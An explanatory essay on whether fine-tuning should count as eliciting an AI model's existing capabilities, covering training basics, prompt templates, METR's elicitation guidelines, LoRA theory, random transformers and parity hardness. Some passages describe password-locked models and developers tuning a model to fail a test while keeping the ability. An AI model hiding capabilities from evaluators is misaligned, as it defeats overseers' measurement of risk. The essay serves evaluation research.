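# The Trivialization Objection to Counting Fine-Tuning as Capability Elicitation

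## Fine-tuning and what it is used to show

Capability elicitation means finding out what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it happens to do when first asked. Evaluators do this partly through prompting, where they reword the request, add worked examples or supply tools. They also fine-tune the model, which changes the model itself through further training. They then credit it with whatever it can do afterwards, and the trivialization objection concerns this step.

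### Weights and how training changes them

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A modern language model has billions of them, most of which are in large matrices. Training changes only these numbers. A language model takes text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

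Before training, a random number generator sets the network's weights, typically to small numbers around zero. This is called random initialisation. The values are random because if all the weights in a layer started out equal, its units would all compute the same thing, receive the same corrections and never come to differ. An untrained network (a random network) spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so its output is gibberish.

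Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The network has to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Its loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Calculus gives the slope of the loss *L* with respect to each weight *w*, and the training program moves every weight a small step downhill:

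*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the step size. The program repeats this over the whole body of text. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

Fine-tuning further adjusts the weights of a model that has already been trained, usually a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the training data are demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses, and training lowers the average of −log *p*(response | request). This is the same loss used in pre-training, computed on different text and usually far less of it.

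Reinforcement learning does not require demonstrations. The model produces several responses to a question, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more probable and the others less so. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave responses to mathematics questions a reward of 1 if they contained the correct final answer and 0 if they did not. They point out that a model that never produces a correct answer never receives a reward, so training has nothing to amplify. Where no rule can check the answer, people can judge the responses instead. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes a procedure in which human labellers rank the model's responses, and a second network, trained to predict those rankings, supplies the reward.

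Either kind of fine-tuning can adjust all the weights or very few numbers. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With *B* at 4,096 by 8 and *A* at 8 by 4,096, the adapter trains only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. People use adapters mainly to save memory, but adapters also show that a very small adjustment can change what a model does. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and its fully fine-tuned version.

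### Why a failed prompt proves little

Suppose someone gives a base model the line "A train covers 60 kilometres in 45 minutes. What is its average speed in kilometres per hour?" On the web, a question like this often appears in a worksheet with another question below it, so the most probable continuation may well be a second question, perhaps about a cyclist. That would be a good prediction of the text, but an evaluator checking for a correct answer would score it zero. Now suppose the evaluator briefly fine-tunes the model on other questions with their solutions, and it then replies "80". The natural interpretation is that the model could already do the calculation before fine-tuning and lacked only the tendency to answer.

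Early commercial models showed this behaviour. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing similar phrases.

Liu and colleagues tested this systematically for mathematics. They gave several base models 500 high-school competition questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output was an attempt to answer or only a continuation of the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed in a suitable template, a fixed piece of text that presents the question as one a user asks and an assistant solves. An unsuitable template can greatly lower a model's scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 per cent over five mathematics benchmarks with the bare question, 26.5 per cent with its own model family's template, and 0.0 per cent with the template from DeepSeek's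 R1 work. The weights were the same in all three runs, so an evaluator who tried only the R1 template would have reported that the model had no mathematical ability.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models saw questions joined to their answers during pre-training, which would make them poor examples of base models. Even if that is true, the score of zero was plainly due to the prompt rather than a lack of capability.

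They then trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning. Its average score before training ranged from 7.9 to 33.1 per cent depending on the template, and training brought all the versions to roughly 40 per cent when the set of questions was suitable. They interpret this as training rebuilding a capability that the bad template had destroyed. But the choice of questions also affected the results. With the Qwen template, training on easy grade-school problems alone nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder tests, which is hard to explain unless the model could already largely do the harder mathematics. With the R1 template, accuracy levelled off at a lower score when the set of questions was narrow. So even in this fairly favourable example, the training data contributed to the improvement in some runs, and how much of the final score comes from the base model is open to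 dispute.

Evaluators have built this kind of experience into their procedures. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published example guidelines that separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A spurious failure has little to do with underlying ability. It can be removed with a small amount of training data or a bug fix, and the same fix works on nearly every other task. METR's examples include refusals on ethical grounds, false claims to be unable to use the internet, bad formatting, and prompts cut short by a software bug. A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a tricky technical concept or lack knowledge of the field. METR asks evaluators to fix spurious failures, or even count those runs as successes, before reporting a score. It describes this approach as informed guesswork and had not confirmed by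 experiment that the types of failure form natural groups.

Evaluators also fine-tune a model to account for what other people may do with it or may have done to it. Somebody may steal the model, or the developer may release its weights, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail a particular test while keeping the ability the test is meant to measure. METR wants active elicitation partly because it makes this harder to do, and suggests checking the evaluation on a model that researchers have deliberately locked with a password.

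### Elicitation, teaching and latent capability

Elicitation means bringing out a capability the model already has, while teaching means giving it one it did not have. The elicitor is the person or procedure that prompts or trains the model in order to find out what it can do. A latent capability is one that people ascribe to a model although its ordinary behaviour does not show it.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a concrete account of how a capability can be present without showing in a model's output. The researchers measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the proper response to an instruction than to the proper response to an unrelated one. The base model Llama-2-7B did so in 80.4 per cent of cases, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions did so in 77.4 per cent. The base model therefore already matched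 instructions to responses as well as the fine-tuned one did. It failed to produce the proper responses because other text, such as a further instruction, was more probable than either response.

If that is right, training should be able to bring out the responses without supplying them, and Hewitt and colleagues found that it does. They had an automated judge compare each model with a version fine-tuned in the ordinary way on 1,030 varied examples, so 50 per cent would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 2.4 per cent of the comparisons before any fine-tuning and 23.7 per cent after fine-tuning only on school mathematics word problems, even though the comparisons covered instructions of all kinds. Word problems do not teach a model to write a biography, so most of that skill must have come from pre-training. The same fine-tuning raised OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately put any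 instruction data into pre-training, from 4.7 to 30.3 per cent. Not every training set has this effect, as fine-tuning on chess games left Llama at 2.1 per cent.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains in general terms why so little training can be enough. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct replies, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model that can already produce all of them needs perhaps one example to learn which kind the questioner wants. Teaching a model something new generally takes much more information, because the training data have to supply predictive structure that the model lacks.

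Nobody can tell from a score which of the two has happened. Donoway and colleagues note that a latent capability and an absent one may look identical before fine-tuning, and that in both cases the score can rise with more training data. A single run may also involve both, with the model learning the expected format from the first few examples and the substance more slowly after that. The training method does not show which has happened either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues against the common habit of treating supervised fine-tuning as elicitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour that it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

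This is a practical problem for anyone who has to report what a model can do, because a score after fine-tuning may reflect the training data rather than the model. For example, a model fine-tuned on a telephone directory printed after pre-training ended will give the right numbers, but only because the fine-tuning supplied them. METR's guidelines guard against the crudest version of this mistake. Under them, models should not train on solutions to the test tasks, and evaluators should make their improvements using a separate development set. But training on a development set can teach a skill as well as reveal one. METR also tells evaluators to make a good-faith effort to train away the "real" failures on the development tasks, and a model that improves in this way may have learned something it could not do before.

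Scores obtained after fine-tuning still provide information about the original model. When Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Llama-3.2-3B, the gain was minimal. After further pre-training on mathematical text, the same model gained much more from reinforcement learning. The result therefore depended on the weights the procedure started from, as it should if it is to measure something about them.

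The distinction matters partly because of risk. Donoway and colleagues observe that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, since this takes little data and computing, whereas the barrier to teaching a model a new capability is higher and more predictable. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, add that regulators and governments now put attention and money into capability evaluation, so the meaning of "can do" matters to people well outside the laboratories.

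One answer is that fine-tuning elicits a capability, rather than teaching it, if the training is brief. In 2022, OpenAI suggested that its procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pre-training and so had limited ability to teach anything new. METR similarly considers what a model could do after "plausible amounts" of further work. Both leave open how much would be too much to count as elicitation.

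According to the trivialization objection, if any amount of fine-tuning counts as elicitation, then every sufficiently large network, even a random one, has every capability, because enough training would produce the relevant behaviour. The word "capability" would then no longer distinguish one model from another.

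## The argument, premise by premise

The objection is a reductio ad absurdum. An evaluator might accept each of its three premises, but together they lead to a conclusion that hardly anyone could accept.

1. A model has a capability if some permitted intervention makes it succeed reliably at the task.
2. Fine-tuning is a permitted intervention, in any amount.
3. For any task that a network of a given size can perform, some course of fine-tuning makes a random network of that size perform it.

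Therefore a random network has every capability that any network of its size can have.

The same goes for trained networks, if we assume that they can learn whatever a random network can. A network trained on most of the web and a randomly initialized network with the same architecture would then have identical lists of capabilities, so the list would describe only the architecture and not the weights.

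This argument seems to have no canonical statement in print, so the version above is a reconstruction. Its main idea does appear in a footnote by Harding and Sharadin, who remark that tuning an existing model differs only in degree from training a new model that starts with the old weights. If they are right, pre-training is a very long fine-tuning of a random network, and an evaluator who permits unlimited fine-tuning has also permitted pre-training. Harding and Sharadin do not themselves draw this conclusion about random networks.

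The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject or restrict one of the premises.

### Premise 1: success under some intervention is enough

Premise 1 generalises what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis of ability. On this analysis, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably does the task across the relevant queries. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the way a program splits text into tokens, and the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities. Harding and Sharadin adapt the analysis from philosophical work on the word "can", and suggest that most machine learning practitioners already assume something like it. The mathematics model that scored zero with the wrong template therefore still counts as able to do the task if it does so reliably under other conditions.

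The word "reliably" matters here. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce any answer to any question, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability that it gives a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Harding and Sharadin conclude that UNIFORM has very few abilities. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu similarly argue that real language models give some probability to a great many token sequences, so the bare possibility of an output is too weak a standard for capability.

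An untrained network behaves much like UNIFORM, so without fine-tuning it is not reliable enough to count as capable. It can qualify only through fine-tuning, which is why the objection needs the other two premises.

Harding and Sharadin themselves object that the orthodox analysis counts coincidental success as capability. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly replies 57, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. One correct answer is not reliable success, but Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from questions to inputs, so an evaluator could write a different instruction for every sum, each containing the right total. A model that can only copy numbers would then succeed on every question, so the orthodox analysis would imply that it can add. This small trivialization problem arises without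 any fine-tuning.

Their remedy is to add a condition about what the model is doing. On their analysis, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They do not mean that the model has a will. An output counts as a try if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task, and they propose a behavioural test for this with two parts. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and it should stay the same when the evaluator changes something that does not. A model that is adding will reply 58 if 23 becomes 24, and will still reply 57 to the original sum if the word "plus" replaces the symbol. A model that is following the instruction to output 57 will reply 57 to 24 + 34 too. The evaluator therefore throws that answer out as no attempt at addition. (For the strategy with a different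 instruction for every sum, the evaluator has to change the question while leaving the instruction alone.)

This condition deals with the copying model but not with the random network. Suppose someone trains a random network on millions of sums until it adds reliably. The network will then pass both parts of the test, because by then it really is adding. The trivialization objection is that this success, though no fluke, belongs to the network after training. A test for trying does not settle whether the untrained network should be credited with the ability.

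Read literally, the analysis also leads to the absurd conclusion in another way. A random network's gibberish is never an attempt at addition, so the claim "if it tries, it succeeds" has no counterexample and is vacuously true. Harding and Sharadin discuss a related difficulty, a model trained so thoroughly against hate speech that it would never try to produce any. They point to an amendment from the philosophical literature, which requires the model to have a practically available action that would succeed if tried. They suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model gives to the relevant outputs. For a random network that probability is negligible, so the amendment would block this way of reaching the absurd conclusion.

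A more drastic reply is to define capability without mentioning interventions at all. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) states that the field has no rigorous, agreed conception of capability, and describes two candidates. On the first, a model has a capability over some domain if its outputs there approximate the right function. On the second, a capability is a function that the model's internal computations carry out. Both definitions exclude the random network. Taken strictly, the output-based definition also excludes a base model that could solve a problem but continues the worksheet instead, so it excludes latent capabilities altogether. The computation-based definition keeps them but requires someone to find the computation.

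### Premise 2: fine-tuning counts, in any amount

Harding and Sharadin would reject premise 2. They identify a model by its architecture and weights. A new prompt changes neither, but fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a second model. The original could not necessarily do what the second model does.

They do not dismiss fine-tuning as a method, however. If a model needs very little compute to learn a task, relative to its original training, they count this as indirect evidence that it already had the ability. They also suggest that the compute required might measure how hard the ability is to elicit. This position is sensible, but an evaluator still has to decide how little compute counts as "very little" and explain why success with that amount is evidence that the model already had the ability.

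Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) also keep fine-tuning out of their definition in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They hold that a model has a capability if it shows it in response to some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability. For translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit. In their experiments, they use fine-tuning to detect capabilities that some prompt would also reveal, and they accept that very large fine-tuning runs teach models new ones.

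Other researchers include fine-tuning in the definition but limit it. The appendix on alignment in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, lists sufficient conditions for calling a model "capable" of a task. One is that people can get the model to do the task by prompt engineering, or by "fine-tuning on a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training". Direct changes to the model's internals also count, as does any other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". Another condition is that the model can do a different task known to require the first.

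The limit on data excludes the random network, which has had no pre-training, because no amount of data can be smaller than none. But "much smaller" has no number attached. The phrase about harnessing latent capabilities assumes the distinction between elicitation and teaching, so it can't be used to draw that distinction. And because these conditions are only sufficient, a model that meets none of them might still be capable.

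The Codex researchers needed the definition to say when a model is misaligned. They call a model misaligned if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, although it can give the preferred one and can tell the two situations apart. They found that Codex wrote buggier code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even with an instruction to write correct code. They inferred from its better performance on clean prompts that it was capable of writing code with fewer bugs. They also assumed, without running the experiment, that a little fine-tuning would enable it to detect the instruction. If unlimited fine-tuning counted, almost any mistake would qualify as misalignment. A random network that printed gibberish when asked for a sorting program would be misaligned rather than incompetent, because enough training could make it both recognise the request and write the program.

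*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) sets a similar limit in defining when a pre-trained model's existing capability is relevant to a new task. Fine-tuning must be able to turn the capability into correct outputs using a dataset far smaller than the pre-training set (|*D*<sub>FT</sub>| ≪ |*D*<sub>PT</sub>|). The capability is strongly relevant if those outputs are correct across the whole range of the task, and weakly relevant if they are correct on only part of it, as when a model relies on a misleading feature that happens to predict the answers in the fine-tuning data.

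So these researchers do not hold the unlimited form of premise 2. The objection still has force against them, because so much depends on a phrase such as "much smaller". If fine-tuning and pre-training differ only in degree, one more example can hardly turn elicitation into teaching, and adding examples one at a time leads from a single demonstration to the whole of pre-training. An evaluator who has to report whether a model can do something dangerous needs some reason for drawing the line at one point rather than another, even though many useful distinctions have vague borders.

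### Premise 3: enough training would work

Premise 3 covers only tasks that some setting of the weights can perform, so it needs evidence that training can reach such a setting from random weights. Today's models are good evidence for the tasks they perform, since each began as a random network. Sometimes far less than full training is enough. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* reports success on many tasks after training only the embeddings, the parts of the network that convert tokens to and from numbers.

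One reply is that a suitable setting might exist even if no practical training procedure would find it. The choice of procedure matters. When Greenblatt and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model that produced tokens from a fixed random distribution, there was no good behaviour to reinforce. Training on demonstrations avoids that obstacle, but suitable data may not exist for a task that nobody can yet demonstrate or mark. Premise 3 is therefore more secure as a claim about what some possible dataset would do than about what an evaluator could do soon.

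The objection to counting unlimited fine-tuning as elicitation still holds if this premise is weakened. If training could bring a random network only as far as school arithmetic, premises 1 and 2 would still lead to the unacceptable conclusion that the untrained network can do school arithmetic.

### Four cases for testing a cutoff

The most natural response is to restrict premise 2, but it is easy to choose a bad restriction. Allowing only one training step would block the argument, but evaluators would lose most of what they learn from fine-tuning. A useful cutoff has to separate elicitation from teaching in cases where we can tell which occurred without relying on the cutoff.

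Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models, which imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker one when it does not. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter programming model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model unless it received the password. We know the locked model has the skill because the same weights display it when given the password, so a cutoff should count the fine-tuning that unlocks it as elicitation. With most other models, Greenblatt and colleagues note, it is unclear whether fine-tuning reveals a hidden capability or restores a lost one. They also warn that naturally hidden skills may be harder to bring out, since they had specifically trained the strong behaviour before locking it. A cutoff that is generous enough for locked models might therefore be too strict for others.

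A network with the same architecture as the locked model but random, untrained weights lacks the skill. No prompt produces it, and the weights contain nothing learned from any text. A cutoff should classify the training that produces the skill as teaching, however well the network performs at the end.

**The arbitrary-table model.** Someone fine-tunes a pre-trained model on a table that randomly pairs 1,000 invented names with 1,000 numbers, until the model can recite the number for every name. Before training, the model could only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right on each name. It lacked the capability, and the fine-tuning taught it. Because the pairs are random, general knowledge doesn't help with them, and learning some gives almost no help with the rest. Donoway and colleagues similarly use random labels as an example of training data with no pattern for a model to generalise.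 After training, the model does have the capability. Harding and Sharadin make a comparable concession when they say it seems fair to say that a man who has memorised every Ming vase can tell real ones from forgeries. The case is a useful check on any cutoff based on how little training is needed, since a model might learn a very short table from a handful of examples.

**The base model on school mathematics.** A base model does poorly on grade-school word problems but does well after brief fine-tuning. People who agree about the other three cases disagree about this one. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis hold that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly selects the format for expressing them. On that view, the base model could already do the mathematics. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment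 Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes critics' reply that if the capability were present, performance should level off after very little training, but on many tasks it keeps improving for much longer.

Measurements by Vergara-Browne and colleagues partly support both sides. They recorded how much code, data and added weights it took to adapt a model to mathematics, translation or following instructions. For some of these tasks, about 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But for models that had only been pre-trained, reaching the best scores typically took megabytes to gigabytes. The answer may therefore depend on how high a score counts as being able to do the mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to pick a single threshold because they see no principled way to do so.

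The disagreement may also be about what a base model must already have for fine-tuning to count as elicitation. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) distinguishes a model's command of the individual steps from its chance of producing a complete correct solution within a given number of attempts. In experiments on synthetic tasks, reinforcement learning that rewarded only final outcomes improved only models that already reached some complete solutions. Mastering the steps was not enough, but training on how to combine them made large gains possible afterwards. A base model that can multiply and convert units, but almost never does both in the right order, has most of what a word problem requires before fine-tuning, and the dispute is over whether it can already solve the problem.

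## What a random network can be trained to do

Premise 3 is that a random network can be fine-tuned to perform any task that a network of its size can perform. Several well-known results seem to support this but prove something weaker. Some show only that suitable weights exist, and others show how large a change to random weights would produce them. For the objection to succeed, gradient descent must also be able to find such weights from data that somebody could supply. Gradient descent is the training method that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error.

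### Suitable weights exist

Universal approximation theorems apply to families that include networks of every size. For any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some network in the family approximates the function within that margin. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) trace the foundational work to Cybenko (1989) and Hornik (1991). They credit Yun and colleagues (2020) with the first such theorem for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

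A simple construction shows why such theorems are plausible. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Consider this combination of three ReLUs:

ReLU(*x* − *v* + 1) + ReLU(*x* − *v* − 1) − 2 · ReLU(*x* − *v*)

The bump equals 1 at *x* = *v*, falls in a straight line to 0 one unit away on either side, and is 0 everywhere else. A sum of many narrow bumps of this kind, with the right heights, can match any continuous curve as closely as desired. This involves no learning, because whoever sets the heights already knows the curve.

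Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, cite the result that if a program answers a yes-or-no question in *T* steps, a network of size roughly *T*² can answer it too. They add that asking whether a network can learn a known function is pointless if we may choose its starting weights, since we could choose weights that already compute the function.

These theorems let the network grow as the task gets harder, which is why premise 3 has to mention size. They also don't show how far a network is from weights that can do the task, because if such weights exist for an architecture, they exist whether training starts from random weights or those of a good language model.

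### How large a change it takes

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, study how much a frozen network, which may be random, must be modified to match a target network that already does the task. They add a low-rank adapter to each of the frozen weight matrices and ask what rank the adapters need for the network to compute exactly what the target computes. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts, so a rank-8 adapter can correct a layer in at most eight independent directions.

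The simplest case has layers that only multiply by matrices. The frozen network, with *L* layers, computes *W<sub>L</sub>*⋯*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*, and the target computes *W̄x*. If *E* = *W̄* − *W<sub>L</sub>*⋯*W*<sub>1</sub> is the difference between them, adapters of rank *R* can remove it completely when

*R* ≥ rank(*E*) / *L*, rounded up.

Each adapter corrects up to *R* directions, and the corrections of the *L* layers add up. For example, suppose two frozen layers each pass a pair of numbers through unchanged, while the target triples the first number and doubles the second. The difference between the target and the frozen network has rank 2. With only one layer, a rank-1 adapter could correct only one of the two numbers. With two layers, rank 1 is enough, because one adapter can make its layer triple the first number and the other can make its layer double the second.

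When the weights are random, the difference normally has full rank, so two layers of 16-by-16 matrices need adapters of rank 8. Zeng and Lee tested this case, and the error fell to almost zero at rank 8. When they pre-trained the frozen network on the target distribution, a lower rank was enough.

The proof assumes that the frozen matrices, and certain sums built from them, are invertible. This is necessary because the proof constructs each adapter by undoing the layers on either side of it, which is impossible if a layer maps some direction to zero. Random matrices meet the condition with probability 1, because a matrix fails to be invertible only if its determinant, a polynomial in its entries, is exactly zero. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), this means *ad* = *bc*, and four numbers drawn independently from continuous distributions satisfy this equation with probability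 0.

To extend the result to ReLU networks, Zeng and Lee use a group of frozen layers to match each layer of a shallower target network. They choose biases that keep every ReLU in the group active except those in its last layer, so the earlier layers behave like plain matrix multiplication. If both networks have width *D* and random weights, and there are *M* frozen layers per target layer, then rank *D*/*M* is enough, which can be tiny when the frozen network is very deep.

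This theorem helps the objection less than it seems to, because its adapters hold about twice as many trainable numbers as the entire target network. For transformers, Zeng and Lee consider a target as large as the frozen network, and they need a rank of half the length of the vectors that represent tokens. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means rank 2,048, which gives the adapter 16.8 million numbers, exactly as many as the matrix itself. The rank-8 adapter described earlier has 0.4 per cent as many. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a small change can make a random network capable, since its adapters are big enough to contain the capable network.

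Which weights can change also matters. Zeng and Lee prove that if the first layer of a random network stays frozen, with probability 1 no adjustment of the later layers can make it match even a one-layer target exactly. All these results establish which adapters exist, but not whether training would find them or whether the trained network would do well on new inputs.

*3D Cell Morphology--Clinical Text Contrastive Learning with Voxel Swin Transformer* (2026) gives a practical example of the difficulty. The researchers added rank-8 adapters to the attention layers of a randomly initialised network for three-dimensional images of cells, and froze its other layers. The network produced nearly the same output whatever the cell looked like. Once they trained all the weights instead, the outputs began to distinguish different structures, and the scores on all four evaluations moved away from chance.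 According to the paper, a small adapter relies on useful structure in the frozen weights. The adapters' failure is compatible with Zeng and Lee's theorem, since their rank may have been too low or they may have been in the wrong places.

Hsu and Lai change only the input to a random network and leave all its weights fixed. The network has a single attention layer, which computes weighted averages over its input. They put a soft prompt, a list of vectors that need not correspond to any words, in front of the input. They solve equations for prompt vectors that make the network average the target function's values at points near the given input. With a long enough prompt, almost every random network of this kind approximates any reasonably smooth function.

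The soft prompt amounts to a table of the function's values, and the network interpolates between the entries. For a bounded-slope function of ten independent variables, the error bound implies that halving the error takes about 64 times as many entries. The result still complicates premise 1, because if arbitrary soft prompts counted as background conditions, a random network could qualify as capable of some tasks without any fine-tuning.

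### What training has found

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* provides the most striking experimental evidence for premise 3. Zhong and Andreas gave two-layer transformers random weights and froze the attention and feed-forward layers, which do the processing between input and output. They trained only the token and position embeddings at the input and the matrix that turns the final vector into token probabilities at the output. In the larger networks, the frozen layers had 25.2 million parameters, while the trained parts had between about 90,000 and 627,000, depending on the task.

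The experiments covered four algorithmic tasks. Modular addition meant adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199. In the needle-in-a-haystack task, the network read up to 30 pairs of markers and values and had to return the value paired with a given marker. Decimal addition used two ten-digit numbers with their digits reversed, which makes carrying easier. In parenthesis balancing, the network had to judge whether all the brackets in a sequence of up to 60 were properly matched.

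Zhong and Andreas compared these networks with fully trained transformers and a fully trained LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. The table shows median test accuracy over ten runs. Width is the length of the vectors inside the network.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Trained transformer, width 1,024 | Trained LSTM, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Trained transformer, width 16 |
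|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.0% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0% | 92.3% | 100.0% | 87.3% | 100.0% |

The wide networks with random layers solved every task, and on decimal addition they did far better than the LSTM. Zhong and Andreas attribute the trained transformer's 92.3 per cent on brackets to poor training settings. At width 16, networks with random layers did worse than fully trained ones on all four tasks. Training only the output matrix was also inadequate, as the network then got 0.4 per cent of modular additions right on new pairs.

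Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present before training and need only the right encoding of inputs and outputs. This comes close to accepting the objection's conclusion for simple tasks. They reason that the frozen layers never changed, so whatever those layers compute, they could compute from the start. But the trained encoding may supply much of the capability. In modular addition, training arranged the embeddings of the numbers in circles, which suits arithmetic that wraps around, and a random network lacks that arrangement.

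The amount of training also far exceeds what evaluators usually mean by fine-tuning. Every task except modular addition took 10,000 steps with 1,000 new examples per step, or ten million examples each. Modular addition used only about 37,600 different pairs, but the network was trained on the full set 5,000 times.

The method did much worse when the task required storing arbitrary information. One test required the network to memorise random values for 262,144 pairs of numbers, a much larger version of the arbitrary table. A transformer of width 128 learned 80.5 per cent of the values with full training and 4.5 per cent with its inner layers frozen. The frozen version had fewer trainable parameters, and it also stored much less in each one, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88 under full training.

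Zhong and Andreas also trained networks on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. The network with random inner layers wrote largely grammatical sentences that made little sense together. Its loss was 2.64, compared with 1.35 for the fully trained network, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 7 per cent rather than about 26 per cent. Adding more random layers did not help.

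Their explanation is that training the embeddings steers the computation into a small part of the network's internal space, where the random layers happen to do something useful. To test this, they trained wide random networks to imitate smaller transformers, and the error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 32. The method is therefore poorly suited to tasks that need many independent quantities at once, though a network may still learn those tasks with full training.

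Other experiments with frozen random layers are less encouraging. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a six-layer random transformer did no better than guessing on one binary task in 50,000 steps. It learned something on copying and addition, but less than a network with frozen layers from Google's pre-trained Gemma model. In *Large Language Models — the Future of Fundamental Physics?*, Heneka, Nieser and colleagues (2025) adapted a small language model to simulated maps of the universe. They report that fine-tuning the model's inner layers did not help when those layers started with random weights, whereas the pre-trained version outperformed specialised networks of the same size. Pre-training on text evidently helped even though the maps contained no text.

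### Where gradient descent fails

All these experiments used tasks on which gradient descent makes at least some progress for some network. Parity is the standard example of a task on which it fails. The input is a string of bits, and the network must output whether the number of ones in a certain subset of them is odd or even, without being given the subset.

Parity is difficult for gradient descent because a nearly correct solution is no more accurate than guessing. If the answer is the parity of bits 1, 4 and 7, a network that uses only bits 1 and 4 will be right exactly half the time on random inputs. Small changes to the weights therefore give almost no sign of whether they are in the right direction.

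*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves a limit on training a network to compute the parity of an unknown subset of its input bits. The variation in the gradient from one possible subset to another is at most *G*²/|*H*|, where *G* measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights and |*H*| is the number of possible subsets. With 30 bits there are 2³⁰ subsets, about a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct. In the paper's experiments, a network large enough to compute any of these parities made no progress beyond chance at around 30 bits. A larger network would not remove the problem, because the bound holds for every architecture.

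That bound is an average over all subsets, so one particular parity might still be easy. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, rule this out for networks with one layer of ReLUs and Gaussian starting weights, trained by a standard noisy form of gradient descent. The number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits. Yet a network with one more ReLU than there are relevant bits can compute the parity perfectly, and ordinary algebra can identify those bits from a modest number of examples. So this kind of training does not find suitable weights in any reasonable time, even though they exist and the data contain enough information to determine them.

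The result depends on how the random weights are drawn. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent efficiently learns the parity of all the input bits if every starting weight in the hidden layer is +1 or −1 at random. Each hidden unit then in effect counts how many bits agree with its weights, and the input's parity can be determined from whether that count is odd or even. With Gaussian weights, the same training does no better than guessing unless it runs for an exponential number of steps. Abbe and Sandon show that training on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn, but only from starting weights carefully constructed to imitate such an algorithm.

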